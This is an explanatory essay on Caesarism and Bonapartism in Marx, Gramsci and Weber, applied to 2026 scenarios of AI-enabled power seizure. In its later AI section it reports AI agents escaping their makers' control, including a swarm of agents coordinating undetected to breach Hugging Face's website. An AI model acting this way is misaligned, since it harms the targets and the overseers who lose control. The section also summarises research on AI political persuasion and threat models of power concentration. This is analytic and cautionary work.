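# Caesarism and Bonapartism in scenarios of AI-empowered seizure of power

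## What is Bonapartism, and how did Marx explain it?

Caesarism is personal rule by a leader who claims the direct support of the masses against parliament, parties and other established institutions. Bonapartism primarily means the politics of the French emperors Napoleon I and his nephew Napoleon III, and of their followers. Karl Marx used the term more theoretically, for rule by an executive that stands above the social classes because none of them can govern. Writers often treat Caesarism and Bonapartism as near-synonyms, and Napoleon III's regime is the standard example of both. Both concepts concern what a single ruler's power rests on, so they are relevant to the worry that one person might use AI to seize or keep control of a state.

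Caesarism and Bonapartism are named after Julius Caesar and Napoleon Bonaparte. Caesar was the Roman general who crossed the Rubicon in 49 BC and started the civil war that led to the rule of the emperors. Bonaparte took power in France by a coup in November 1799 (the 18th of Brumaire in the revolutionary calendar), asked the voters to approve the new order, and became emperor in 1804. The word "Caesarism" came later. *Caesarism in the Post-Revolutionary Age* (Prutsch 2020) traces its modern meaning to Auguste Romieu, a former French prefect who published *L'ère des Césars* in 1850. Romieu thought that parliamentary debate was leading France into civil war, and that nobody could revive hereditary monarchy because nobody believed in it any more, so only force was left. He expected a succession of masters, each of whom would last only as long as his luck.

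Romieu's version has no popular mandate. He detested the crowd and wanted the army to chastise it. Appealing to voters over the heads of their representatives now seems central to the idea, but that owes more to what Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte did over the next two years. Prutsch includes this appeal in his working definition, which is authoritarian leadership by one person whose right to rule rests on the people's approval, with representative bodies absent or neutralised. The ruler usually seeks that approval by calling a plebiscite, a yes-or-no vote on power he already holds.

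### France from 1848 to 1852

In February 1848 a revolution in Paris drove out King Louis-Philippe and founded the Second Republic, which gave all adult men the vote. In June the government moved to close the National Workshops, its relief scheme for the unemployed, and workers in the east of the city put up more than a thousand barricades. The army under General Cavaignac crushed them in four days. The constitution of that November set up a single legislative chamber and a president whom voters would elect directly for four years. Both could claim to speak for the nation, but the president had the broader popular mandate.

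Louis-Napoleon, nephew of the first emperor, had tried to seize power in 1836 and 1840 and failed absurdly both times. In the presidential election of December 1848 he won 5.5 million votes (74.2 per cent), and Cavaignac came second with under 1.5 million (19.5 per cent). Conservative leaders such as Adolphe Thiers had backed Louis-Napoleon because, according to the historian Roger Price in *The French Second Empire*, they took him for a weak man, a clown they could use.

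The conservatives then won the parliamentary elections of May 1849, with 53 per cent of the vote for their alliance, the Party of Order. The radical left's quarter of the vote frightened them, and the by-elections of March 1850 frightened them more. They responded with the electoral law of 31 May 1850, which required voters to have lived in one place for three years and workers to prove this with a certificate from their employer. Marx wrote that the law took the vote from at least three million of ten million voters, and called it "the coup d'etat of the bourgeoisie". Price likewise writes that about a third of the electorate lost the vote, with a much higher share in the big cities. Louis-Napoleon let the law pass, and according to Marx actively helped it, but then carefully distanced himself from it.

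Louis-Napoleon's term was to end in May 1852, and the constitution barred him from standing again. On 19 July 1851 the Assembly voted 446 to 278 in favour of revising the constitution, well short of the three-quarters majority required. On 4 November he asked the deputies to repeal the electoral law and give every man his vote back. They refused on 13 November, by 355 to 348. Their refusal helped him, because an elected president could now tell the country that he wanted all men to vote and that parliament did not.

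The coup took place on the night of 1 to 2 December 1851. Its planners called it Operation Rubicon and chose the date because it was the anniversary of Napoleon's coronation and of his victory at Austerlitz. Troops occupied key points in Paris while police arrested leading deputies and generals in their beds. Placards announced that the Assembly was dissolved, universal male suffrage was restored and the capital was under a state of siege. About seventy barricades went up in Paris and revolts broke out in the provinces, but the army suppressed the resistance in both. Political scientists now call such an act a self-coup, in which someone who lawfully holds office seizes unlawful powers.

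On 20 and 21 December the voters approved, by about 7.5 million to 650,000. The vote was not free, because opposition leaders were in prison, eight departments had been under martial law since before the coup, and the authorities printed only "yes" ballots, so a man who wanted to vote "no" had to supply his own. Still, Prutsch argues that Louis-Napoleon did not need fraud to win his majority, but doubts that he would have accepted defeat. A second plebiscite in November 1852, with 7.8 million in favour and some 253,000 against, made him Emperor Napoleon III.

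### Marx's explanation

Karl Marx wrote *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852) within weeks of the coup, as articles for a friend's journal in New York. He was responding to two rival accounts. He thought Victor Hugo had made Louis-Napoleon look great by treating the coup as one man's crime, and that Pierre-Joseph Proudhon had ended up excusing the coup by presenting it as the natural result of earlier history. In his 1869 preface, Marx wrote that the French class struggle "made it possible for a grotesque mediocrity to play a hero's part". His explanation therefore could not depend on any special talent in Louis-Napoleon, and he built it from the condition of each class and of the state.

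The propertied classes could not agree on a ruler. The Party of Order joined two royalist factions. The Legitimists stood for large landed property and wanted the old Bourbon line back, while the Orleanists stood for finance and industry and wanted Louis-Philippe's family. Only one dynasty could hold the throne, so the factions could rule together only in a parliamentary republic, which they disliked. The debate over revising the constitution in 1851 raised the question of which king to restore, and the party broke apart.

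They were also afraid of their own institutions. A free press, public meetings and elections had helped the bourgeoisie against the aristocracy, but now workers and small traders were using them too. A parliament that governed by debate and majority vote could not easily justify silencing the majority outside it. The bourgeoisie concluded, in Marx's phrase, that "in order to save its purse it must forfeit the crown", meaning that it had to give up governing to keep its property. It had suppressed radical newspapers and replaced juries with military commissions, which removed protections it would later want for itself. After December 1851, its own press was suppressed and its own juries were replaced in the same way.

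Businessmen turned against their deputies, whose quarrels with the president seemed bad for trade. Bankers held government debt and favoured whoever looked stable. Marx quotes *The Economist* of 29 November 1851, three days before the coup, which said the president was seen as "the guardian of order" on every stock exchange in Europe. Letters that Price cites support this account. One well-connected conservative reported that almost all the bankers and landowners he knew laughed at Louis-Napoleon's imperial pretensions but still thought him the man to rally round. A Legitimist wrote after the coup that there was really no choice between the sabre and "the hideous socialists". The fear of socialism was exaggerated, since the more moderate radicals promised to respect property, but an election was due in 1852 and the left expected to win it.

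Marx gives several reasons why the workers of Paris did not defend the republic in December 1851. The army had beaten them in June 1848, which he thought had left them unable to fight for years. When the law of May 1850 took away their votes, trade was booming and they had work. Before anyone could build barricades against the coup, the police arrested the men who would have commanded them. Marx also argues that a serious workers' rising would have reconciled the bourgeoisie with the army and led to a second defeat like that of June 1848. Price argues more simply that few workers would risk their lives for a conservative assembly that had disfranchised them, against a president who was offering the vote back. Marx leaves that offer out of this part of his argument, though he probably should have included it.

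Peasants made up the bulk of Bonaparte's support. Marx describes millions of families on small plots, each producing most of what it consumed and dealing more with nature than with other people. They lived alike, but nothing connected them, "much as potatoes in a sack form a sack of potatoes". For Marx, they were a class in that their way of life and interests set them against other classes, but not in the sense of having an organisation or national bond through which they could act. He concluded: "They cannot represent themselves, they must be represented." Their representative had to appear as a master with unlimited power who would protect them from above, and the Napoleonic legend led them to expect a man named Napoleon.

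Bonaparte represented the peasants in this sense without serving their interests. Napoleon I had confirmed their ownership of the land that the Revolution gave them. Two generations later, the plots were smaller and heavily mortgaged, and the moneylender had replaced the feudal lord. Defending the smallholding had once freed the peasants, but now it tied them to their creditors. Marx therefore says that the dynasty represented the conservative peasant who wanted his plot saved, not the peasant who wanted to change his condition.

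Historians have challenged Marx's account of the peasantry more than any other part of his analysis. Price agrees with Marx that the countryside was the foundation of Bonaparte's electoral strength. But he also finds that in some regions the peasant vote of 1848 was a challenge to the local landowners, and that by 1849 voters in much of the Massif Central, the Alps and Alsace were supporting the radical left. These voters don't fit Marx's picture of peasants as potatoes in a sack, too isolated to act as a class. Marx knew some of this. He mentions the peasants who took up arms against the coup, and he blames the bourgeoisie for breaking the rural movements that might have taught them independence. Louis-Napoleon also drew support from other classes. He won three-quarters of the vote in 1848, and within Paris his support was highest in the poorer districts.

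### The state's own weight

None of this would have been enough without the French state. Marx counts half a million officials and another half million soldiers. The absolute monarchy had begun this apparatus, the Revolution and Napoleon had centralised it, and every later regime had enlarged it. He complains that revolutions "perfected this machine instead of breaking it". The middle class did not want to shrink it, because it gave their sons salaried posts and supplied the staff for their policy of repression. So whoever controlled the executive also controlled a vast number of livelihoods. The Assembly lost control of the ministries in November 1849, when the president dismissed the last cabinet that answered to parliament, and of the army in early 1851, when he dismissed its general, Changarnier.

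Price calls the army the decisive factor in the coup. Most senior officers were monarchists rather than Bonapartists, but they obeyed because Louis-Napoleon was the lawful head of the executive and they were used to obeying. General Magnan, who commanded in Paris, had been promised a written order that would in effect absolve him of personal responsibility. Twenty generals swore loyalty to the president shortly before the coup, but much of the army's obedience was to his office rather than to him personally. Louis-Napoleon still depended on people who might have refused, and advanced AI might remove that dependence.

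Louis-Napoleon also had a force of his own. Marx describes the Society of 10 December, which Bonapartist agents organised in 1849 under the pretext of a charity and named after the date of the presidential election. He gives it ten thousand members, drawn from what he calls the lumpenproletariat: discharged soldiers, swindlers, beggars and others without a settled place in any class. On the president's tours they packed the trains, posed as the people, shouted "Vive l'Empereur" and beat up republicans under police protection. Louis-Napoleon gave the troops champagne and garlic sausage at reviews, and fifteen francs a man on the day of the coup. Marx is at his most abusive here. The Society cannot explain much of Louis-Napoleon's success, because ten thousand hired or half-hired enthusiasts do not produce five and a half million votes, but it could make his support visible in the places where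 he needed it seen.

Marx seems to give several answers to the question of whom the regime represented. He writes that the state under Louis-Napoleon "seems" to have become completely independent, yet is "not suspended in the air", because Louis-Napoleon represents the peasants. But Louis-Napoleon also sees it as his task to safeguard "bourgeois order", and he is the chief of the lumpenproletariat. A critic could fairly say that a theory that gives the regime so many social bases explains too little. The answers fit together better if one separates who voted for him (the peasants), whose interests his government protected (property owners'), and who staffed it (his hangers-on).

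Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte attacked the elites' political power but protected their wealth, so "a strongman with the masses against the elites" describes only half of Bonapartism. He shut down the elites' parliament, muzzled their newspapers, and confiscated the estates of the House of Orleans. He also handed out railway concessions, dissolved the workers' associations, and halved the wine tax for the middle class, which bought wholesale, while doubling it for the people, who bought by retail. Property in general was safer than before, even though a particular family could lose its own. Marx argued that Bonaparte was "somebody solely because he has broken the power of that middle class", but that by protecting its wealth he kept reviving its political power and so had to break it again every day. Marx expected these contradictory favours to turn all classes against him, but the Empire lasted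 until 1870, through years of rapid industrial growth.

### Marx against the word "Caesarism"

In the June 1869 preface to the second edition of *The Eighteenth Brumaire*, Marx hoped that his book would help to get rid of "so-called Caesarism", which he called a schoolroom phrase then current especially in Germany. He argued that class struggle in ancient Rome and in modern society had such different foundations that the political figures it produced had no more in common than the Archbishop of Canterbury has with the High Priest Samuel. In Rome, the struggle took place within a privileged minority, between the free rich and the free poor, while the slaves who produced most of the wealth took no part. Marx borrowed a saying from the economist Sismondi that the Roman proletariat lived at the expense of society, whereas modern society lives at the expense of the proletariat. A Roman crowd could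 demand bread from the state, but it could not stop production because it did not do the producing.

This is a strong point against Romieu, who had argued that Europe would get Caesars because it resembled late Rome. It is weaker against someone who uses "Caesarism" only to describe a form of rule in which one man governs by acclamation and the assemblies have no power, since two regimes can share that form and have quite different causes. Marx objects to inferring a regime's causes from its name. He was just as strict about the closer parallel between Napoleon and his nephew Louis Bonaparte, since the same "Napoleonic" land policy had opposite effects fifty years apart. The word stayed in use despite his objection, and Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist, took it up in prison and defined it by a deadlock between opposed forces.

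## How did Gramsci make Caesarism a general concept?

Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937) was leading the Italian Communist Party when Mussolini's police arrested him in November 1926. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci*, he filled thirty-three notebooks in captivity between 1929 and 1935, none of them meant for publication. Comparisons of Mussolini with Caesar were popular in Fascist Italy, and *Selections from the Prison Notebooks of Antonio Gramsci* (1971) suggests that they gave Gramsci the word "Caesarism". He scorned these comparisons, but he adopted the word and asked what kind of situation produces such a ruler.

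Gramsci defined Caesarism by a deadlock between two opposed forces, so evenly matched that continuing to fight would ruin both. This is usually called a catastrophic equilibrium. He calls the progressive side A and the reactionary side B. Either may defeat the other, but they may also weaken each other until a third force, C, comes in from outside and subjugates what remains of both. By "forces" he mainly means social classes and the groups that follow them, though he was writing under a prison censor and often chose neutral words.

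Gramsci's first example is Italy after the death of Lorenzo de' Medici in 1492, when the balance between the Italian states collapsed and foreign powers moved in. This example lacks the element he adds for Caesarism proper, a great personality who takes on the task of "arbitration" between the two sides.

France in 1851 fits the scheme only loosely, because the Paris workers had been beaten in June 1848 and were much weaker than the propertied classes. Gramsci allows for this by saying that a deadlock can come from a "momentary" political weakness of the dominant side. He counts four rival camps within the French ruling class, whose quarrels let the opposing side advance before it was ready. This is close to Marx's explanation, but it stretches the definition, because a rich and powerful class that can't agree on a ruler now counts as deadlocked with a much weaker opponent.

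### Progressive and reactionary Caesars

Gramsci calls a Caesarism progressive if it helps the progressive force win, even with compromises, and reactionary if it helps the reactionary force win. His progressive examples are Caesar and Napoleon I, and his reactionary examples are Napoleon III and Bismarck, the chancellor who unified Germany.

These labels depend on a view of where history was heading, and someone who doesn't share Gramsci's Marxism might well count the Second Empire's industrial growth as progress. Gramsci himself partly agrees. He writes that no restoration brings back the old order whole, and that French society in 1851 could still develop in its existing form, which it did under Napoleon III. Antonini (2021), in *Moderno principe e cesarismo nella filosofia politica di Gramsci*, therefore describes the Second Empire as "relatively progressive" and argues that Gramsci remodelled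 his two-way scheme around this intermediate case.

Gramsci also asks whether the ruler founds a new type of state or adjusts the old one. He thinks the innovations under Caesar and Napoleon I were so many and so deep that they amounted to a revolution, while under Napoleon III the state evolved but remained the same type. This distinction is easier to apply, because one can compare institutions before and after the ruler took power. Napoleon III, for example, kept the centralised administration he had inherited.

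Gramsci explained the difference by arguing that the opponents in Caesar's Rome and Napoleon I's France could gradually merge, and to some extent did. He thought that the main opponents in the twentieth century could not, and that a Caesar would make them more hostile to each other. A modern Caesar therefore can only keep the opposing side weak, without settling the conflict, which is why Gramsci describes modern Caesarism as "more a police than a military system".

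### What changed after 1848

Up to the time of Napoleon III, a would-be Caesar needed regular troops and a well-planned coup. Gramsci argues that mass parties and trade unions then changed the technique. An opponent could bribe or frighten their paid officials, and small groups of citizens might have almost limitless money to do so. The forces that kept order had also grown well beyond the army. Gramsci counts private organisations and even entire political parties among them, since these could watch opponents and stop them before they acted.

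He had seen this happen in Italy, where fascist squads burned down union offices across the north in 1921 and 1922, and the king invited Mussolini to lead a coalition government in October 1922. Little of the violence came from the regular army. The modern Caesar relied less on soldiers, but for Gramsci he could no longer do without a structured mass organisation, which is why Antonini calls the twentieth-century form "party Caesarism".

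The growth of parties also underlies Gramsci's claim that there can be a Caesarist solution without a Caesar. His example is Ramsay MacDonald, Britain's first Labour prime minister, whose governments he saw as compromises of this kind. He says the degree of Caesarism rose in 1931, when MacDonald stayed on as head of a government with a Conservative majority. In Italy, he traces the steps from Mussolini's coalition of October 1922, through the suppression of press freedom in January 1925, to the dissolution of the opposition parties on 8 November 1926. He concludes that every coalition government is "a first stage of Caesarism", which may or may not go further.

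Scholars disagree about what Gramsci meant by "Caesarism without a Caesar." Alberto Burgio takes it as a hint at a democratic, collective version that the Communist Party might carry out. Antonini replies that the context is coalition government, and that Gramsci was describing how all groups converge on one party until it fills the political scene. Her reading fits the passage better, since Gramsci's next examples are MacDonald and Mussolini. But calling all coalitions incipient Caesarism is still too broad. Most end at the next election, and applying the word to them drops the element of personal rule that made it useful.

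### Soldiers, officials and Gramsci's own warning

Gramsci thought the army and the civil service had interests of their own. In much of Europe, he argues, their posts mattered most to small and middling rural landowners, who lived on income from land and feared any organisation among the peasants. If the countryside became restless, officers and officials from this group might suppress the unrest by force, and then demand favourable laws and a share of the leading posts from the upper classes. A ruler who relied on them had to consider their demands.

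Gramsci also distinguishes Caesarism from plain military rule. In Spain and Greece, generals ruled between constitutional governments but created no lasting political ideology. Antonini infers that Gramsci did not regard such regimes as Caesarist, because they had no roots in society.

Gramsci calls Caesarism "a polemical-ideological formula, and not a canon of historical interpretation". He treats the scheme of A, B and C as a hypothesis that the historian has to fill in, and considers it an error of method to think that the balance of forces explains everything. He says that nobody could understand the coup of December 1851 without studying the French military groups and the peasantry.

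His best example is the Dreyfus affair, which divided France in the 1890s after a court martial wrongly convicted Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer, of treason. Gramsci believed that the movement in Dreyfus's defence stopped a reactionary Caesarism that was already forming. Part of the ruling bloc turned against the bloc's most reactionary wing, with support from the urban lower classes, who were led by reformist socialists. The Assembly of 1851 could not draw on such support because it had taken the vote away from many people in those classes. Whether a crisis produces a Caesar therefore depends partly on who is willing to ally with whom, and the A-B-C scheme can't predict that.

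### Weber's elected Caesars

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) explained Caesarism by how politicians come to lead, not by a deadlock. In his 1918 essay on parliament and government in Germany, included in *Political Writings*, he argues that leaders used to rise because a circle of notables recognised their ability and they then distinguished themselves in parliament. Once the masses take an active part in politics, a leader gains power by winning their trust directly, through demagogy, and Weber thinks that "every democracy has this tendency". He sees a plebiscite less as a choice between options than as a profession of belief in someone who claims a calling to lead.

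Weber's examples include the American president and the British prime minister of the First World War, whose position rested more on the people's trust than on parliament's. He also includes elected city bosses in the United States, who he thought had brought municipal corruption under control because voters let them choose their own administrators. None of these leaders had to overthrow a constitution, since Caesarism for Weber is a way of selecting leaders that can exist inside a constitutional state.

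Whether it stays there depends largely on parliament. Weber lists five things that a parliament guarantees against a Caesarist leader: his power is stable, it is under control, citizens keep their legal protections, politicians prove themselves in parliamentary work before they seek the people's trust, and he can be removed peacefully once he has lost that trust. Referendums can't replace this because they allow only a yes or a no, so nobody can bargain over the terms, and a "no" does not oblige anyone to take over the government. Weber also expected officials to rule unchecked without a parliament to question them.

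Baehr, a historian of the term, describes this as an attempt to combine Caesarism with parliament. The combination was fragile. Weber blamed Bismarck for tolerating no independent minds and leaving the nation without political education, which suggests that a successful Caesar can ruin the parliament that is supposed to restrain him. After Germany's defeat in 1918, Weber lost confidence that parliament could supply or control strong leaders, and he campaigned for a directly elected president with the power to dissolve it. As Prutsch points out, that left the masses as the only judge of the leader, and Weber had always described them as gullible and emotional.

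In a note reprinted in *The Gramsci Reader* (2000), Gramsci complains that Italian governments had broken up the parties and let the bureaucracy become a "state/Bonapartist party," then refers to Weber's essay. Both men thought that officials gain power when parties and parliaments are weak.

Their accounts still lead to different predictions. Gramsci thinks a Caesar is likely during a struggle that neither side can win, and he tells us to ask which social force the ruler helps. His account does not require elections, and his examples include Julius Caesar and Oliver Cromwell, neither of whom owed his power to a mass electorate. Weber expects any mass democracy, even a calm and prosperous one, to produce leaders who bypass their parties and appeal directly to the public. He expects these leaders to do more damage where parliament is weak, and he tells us to ask how the country could get rid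 of them.

Both accounts help explain the French case. Weber's fits the presidential election of December 1848, when a new mass electorate chose Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, a man with a famous name, by a landslide. But it doesn't explain why he could abolish the Assembly three years later. Gramsci's account of a divided ruling class is more helpful there.

### Is the concept too loose?

One objection is that "Caesarism" covers too much. In the newsletter essay *On Caesarism*, a scholar of authoritarian regimes tries to build a narrow definition from Napoleon III. The definition requires a charismatic leader with military associations who breaks with the previous regime, rule that makes a ritual of mass approval, and a modernising order with little use for intermediate institutions. This definition still covers Mussolini's Italy, Nasser's Egypt and Park Chung-hee's South Korea. Without the military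 element it would also cover Salazar's Portugal, and without modernisation, Franco's Spain. The scholar doubts that grouping such different regimes together is more informative than using established categories such as "military regime" or "personalist regime".

The other objection is that the word is partisan. *On Caesarism* notes that critics have applied it to American presidents from Franklin Roosevelt to Barack Obama, mostly to suggest they were illegitimate, while some writers on the American right use it today for a ruler they expect or want. Weber's later work lends some support to this objection. He moved from "Caesarism" to "charisma", partly, Prutsch thinks, because the older word was too polemical for a science of society. The historian Franco De Felice, writing on Gramsci in the 1970s, rejected the term's analytical value outright.

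Antonini replies that Gramsci's categories always rest on particular historical cases. *From Catastrophe to Crisis* (Dainotto, 2021), a review of her book on the subject, quotes her judgement that Bonapartism in Marx and Gramsci is "a well-defined concept, circumscribed in its content". She connects it to what Gramsci called an organic crisis, a long period in which much of society no longer accepts the leadership of the ruling class but nothing is strong enough to replace it. On this view, Caesarism postpones the collapse without removing its causes. Prutsch instead deliberately treats the concept as "open", because a fixed definition would hide how its meaning changed.

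Antonini shows that Gramsci used the concept carefully, but two observers could still classify a new case differently. She also links Caesarism to organic crisis, which in Dainotto's summary runs from Napoleon III to fascism. If the deadlock lasted for most of a century, it can't by itself explain why a Caesar appeared in 1851 or 1922 and not in the years between. Prutsch's openness suits a history of the idea, but it helps less in deciding whether a new case counts as Caesarism.

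### Conditions for testing a case

A useful test must use conditions that an observer can check without knowing how events will turn out. The five conditions below draw on Marx, Gramsci and Weber, and Louis-Napoleon met all of them in December 1851. Many cases will meet only some. For instance, a general who never seeks popular approval has no mandate, and a popular president who still needs the legislature's votes has not bypassed it.

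- Deadlock: no side can govern securely or defeat its opponents, and the lawful ways out have failed, as the attempt to revise the French constitution did in July 1851.
- Direct popular mandate: the ruler claims the approval of the people as a whole, through an election or plebiscite, and not through a party or parliament.
- Bypassed legislature: the ruler dissolves the assembly, ignores it or leaves it without real power, so that it can no longer block or remove him.
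- Executive independence: he can act against the classes or parties that helped him into power, even if he goes on protecting their property.
- Dependence on soldiers and officials: his orders take effect only if large numbers of people carry them out, so he has to keep those people obedient through law, pay or conviction. Every ruler whom Marx, Gramsci and Weber discussed was in this position.

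## Which AI scenarios describe a Caesarist rise to power?

Writers on AI and political power often describe something like Caesarism, but they rarely use the word. Research groups that study AI-empowered seizures of power mostly speak of "power concentration" or "AI-enabled coups", and their main reports do not use Caesarism or Bonapartism as analytic terms. The Moroccan news site lodj.ma uses the term explicitly in a French-language outline of Donald Trump's politics. A chapter titled "Techno-Césarisme et alliance avec la Silicon Valley" presents Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel as wanting technology to replace the democratic state. Another heading concerns presidential decisions that bypass Congress. "Techno-Caesarism" here seems to mean an elected president who bypasses the legislature with the help of the people who own the technology.

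That is a chapter heading from a minor outlet rather than a theory, and it concerns Trump's allies more than AI systems. Because the label is rare, a better test is whether the leader in a scenario claims a direct popular mandate and uses it against the legislature. Only some scenarios have such a leader.

### Anger at AI as a route to power

The closest match is Matthew Botvinick's (2026) essay *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* ("AI populism and the hyper-authoritarian spiral"), which the French journal *Le Grand Continent* published on 2 December. Botvinick, a researcher at Yale and at the AI company Anthropic who writes in a personal capacity, argues that anger at AI could bring to power the people who would turn AI into an instrument of absolute domination.

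Botvinick begins by welcoming a change in public opinion. Americans have learned that AI systems sometimes escape their makers' control and try to break into government websites, and that AI is exposing security flaws that criminal networks are preparing to exploit. He thinks the federal government urgently needs to legislate, because otherwise companies will compete by cutting back on safety. An alarmed public could help get a law passed.

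He doubts that it will. He thinks much of the American debate has turned into plain indignation at symbols such as data centres or at the heads of AI companies personally. He says the dominant theme of the 2026 midterm campaign was that a handful of corrupt oligarchs have captured the government and impose their will on "true Americans". This is AI populism, a politics that sets ordinary people against the companies and elites that build AI. Botvinick worries that people concerned only with controlling the machines will forget to ask how we can control those who use them to govern us.

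The argument depends on anger at the owners of AI leading to control of AI by a new ruler, and it isn't hard to see how a president might bring this about. If voters object mainly to the people who run the companies, he can satisfy them by forcing those people out or making them hand their best models to the government. The models would be as powerful as before, but he would now control them. Marx similarly complained that French revolutions changed who held the state machine and left it stronger. A demand for legal limits on what anyone, including the president, may do with AI would be much harder to satisfy by acting against company leaders. That is a good reason to care, as Botvinick does, about exactly what the angry public is asking for.

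Botvinick works for Anthropic, whose chief executive is one of the targets of this anger, and the company would benefit if readers came to see the anger as dangerous. That doesn't make his argument wrong, and he also asks for federal legislation that would presumably bind Anthropic. But the midterm campaign is evidence only for the first step of his argument, the public mood, and the later steps are a forecast.

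### The Washington assembly of September 2026

Botvinick's clearest example is the Pro-Human Assembly, held in Washington on 15 September 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, spoke just before Steve Bannon, who ran Trump's winning 2016 campaign. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) reported the event for Bloomberg in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*. The assembly followed an incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents worked together undetected to breach the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days before the assembly, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the breach in an essay promising to slow the development of the most advanced systems.

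Both speakers warned of catastrophe and attacked the billionaires. Sanders said nearly all decisions about AI had been made by "a handful of the richest people in the world". Bannon accused the chief executives of wanting to "socialize all the risk" and keep the gains for themselves. He praised Sanders's summary of the danger and said the two were trying to rise above partisanship.

Sanders and Bannon disagreed about who should act. Sanders wanted Congress to act and planned to introduce a bill the following week to ban superintelligent AI, meaning systems that surpass human abilities and might escape human control. Bannon wanted the president to take executive action because legislation on such a complicated subject would "take a while".

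Bannon's preference for executive orders is Caesarist in one respect, because it takes a popular demand away from the legislature and gives it to one man on the ground that the legislature is too slow. It is not Caesarist in itself, since American presidents routinely issue such orders. Sanders makes a version of the same complaint but leaves the decision with several hundred elected people who have to bargain over it. Weber valued parliaments partly for this bargaining.

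But Trump, the leader Bannon had in mind, did not want the role. The day before the assembly, he had dismissed fears that AI threatens human existence as "a hoax" and rejected new federal rules. Congress was not about to act either. Shepard and Birnbaum report that House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said lawmakers would "potentially" need to impose guardrails but ruled out a moratorium, and that the House was due to recess within two days until after the November elections.

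So a demand with support on both left and right had made no progress in either branch of government. This resembles November 1851, when Louis-Napoleon could blame the Assembly for refusing to restore the vote. A later president who took up the anger at AI companies could blame Congress in a similar way, and he would sound more convincing the longer Congress did nothing. But this isn't a deadlock in Gramsci's sense, because neither side was close to ruining the other and a new Congress could still pass a law.

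### The democratic reply

A defender of the protest would say that Botvinick has mistaken ordinary accountability for a danger. A few companies are making decisions that affect everyone, the public objects, and politicians compete to act on the objection, which is how elections are supposed to work. On this view, the worrying concentration of power is already in the companies, and popular pressure is one of the few things that can reduce it.

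Some on the left see the protest as an opportunity. Common Dreams' *Is AI the Final Populist Tipping Point?* (2026) asks whether the Democrats will embrace a "new AI-fueled economic populism" or keep giving in to "the siren song of big money". It treats corporate money as the threat to democracy and populism as the remedy. Politics and Rights Review's *Is the AI Backlash Becoming a New Democratic Movement?* (2026) links the backlash to a growing public demand to decide how the data centres and power lines behind AI are built. People who live near a data centre have to share the land and the electricity supply with it, so objecting to one can be a sensible local demand, even though Botvinick treats data centres as symbols.

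The World Socialist Web Site's *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026) condemned Sanders and the union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten for sharing a platform with Bannon and with Amy Kremer, who organised the Washington rally on 6 January 2021, the day of the attack on the Capitol. It said the event marked the emergence of an alliance between the Democratic left, the union bureaucracy and "the fascist right". This is a hostile account from a small revolutionary party, and sharing a stage for one day is weak evidence of an alliance. The account still raises the question Gramsci asked about the Dreyfus affair, in which a coalition across class lines stopped a Caesar. A coalition against AI companies could restrain a would-be ruler in the same way or supply his voters, depending on what its members will accept from him in return for action.

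The democratic reply is right about most of what happened in 2026. Voters were complaining about powerful companies and a senator was writing a bill, and neither weakens a legislature. Botvinick grants that public alarm could produce good law. His warning becomes serious when the movement stops caring how the companies are brought under control and would be content to let a president do it alone and keep that control.

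### Does AI make a leader more persuasive?

A leader who rose on anger at AI could also use AI to campaign, for example by having a chatbot argue with every voter individually. Louis-Napoleon had to travel the country with hired enthusiasts to make his support visible. Experiments from 2025 give some idea of how much chatbots would help.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested how talking with a chatbot affects support for real candidates. About two months before the 2024 American presidential election, some 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and rated the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. The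 3.9-point shift was roughly four times the effect that earlier studies had found for television-style campaign advertisements. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 people respectively, the chatbots moved opposition voters by around ten points.

Ten points would decide most elections, but researchers had recruited the participants to hold a political conversation. A campaign has to get voters to start one, and its opponents can run chatbots too. The chatbots also persuaded mainly by offering factual claims and evidence, some of them false, and made little use of psychological tricks. The experiment shows that AI can win votes for a candidate, but not that it can create the personal faith in a leader that Weber described.

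A much larger study suggests that those who can train models to persuade would gain most from AI persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the message to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

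The researchers made even a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. So as long as elections stay competitive, any well-organised party can use the technique, and it gives a would-be Caesar no special advantage. He would gain one if he could keep his rivals from using it, for example by deciding which models people may use and how companies train them, but he would already need to hold office to do that. AI persuasion therefore looks more useful for keeping a popular mandate than for winning one. However, the models in both studies are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may persuade better.

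### How likely are the routes that need a mandate?

Rule by a popular leader is only one of the ways in which AI could concentrate power. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) surveys them in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought. Its author, a LessWrong user, estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is a 50 per cent chance that both assumptions hold, the chance of this outcome through these scenarios falls to about 11.5 per cent.

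By nonplus's estimate, heads of government play a part in most of this risk. In one of the two likeliest routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI. In the other, a democracy's leader joins forces with one of the top AI companies. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent, or roughly a third of the total. The author gives this lower figure mainly because a company's own government can notice the company's growing strength and step in.

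According to nonplus, the ranges for these numbers are wide and combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The difference between 23 per cent and, say, 15 or 30 therefore means little. The ranking of the routes is more useful because it comes with a reason that readers can dispute.

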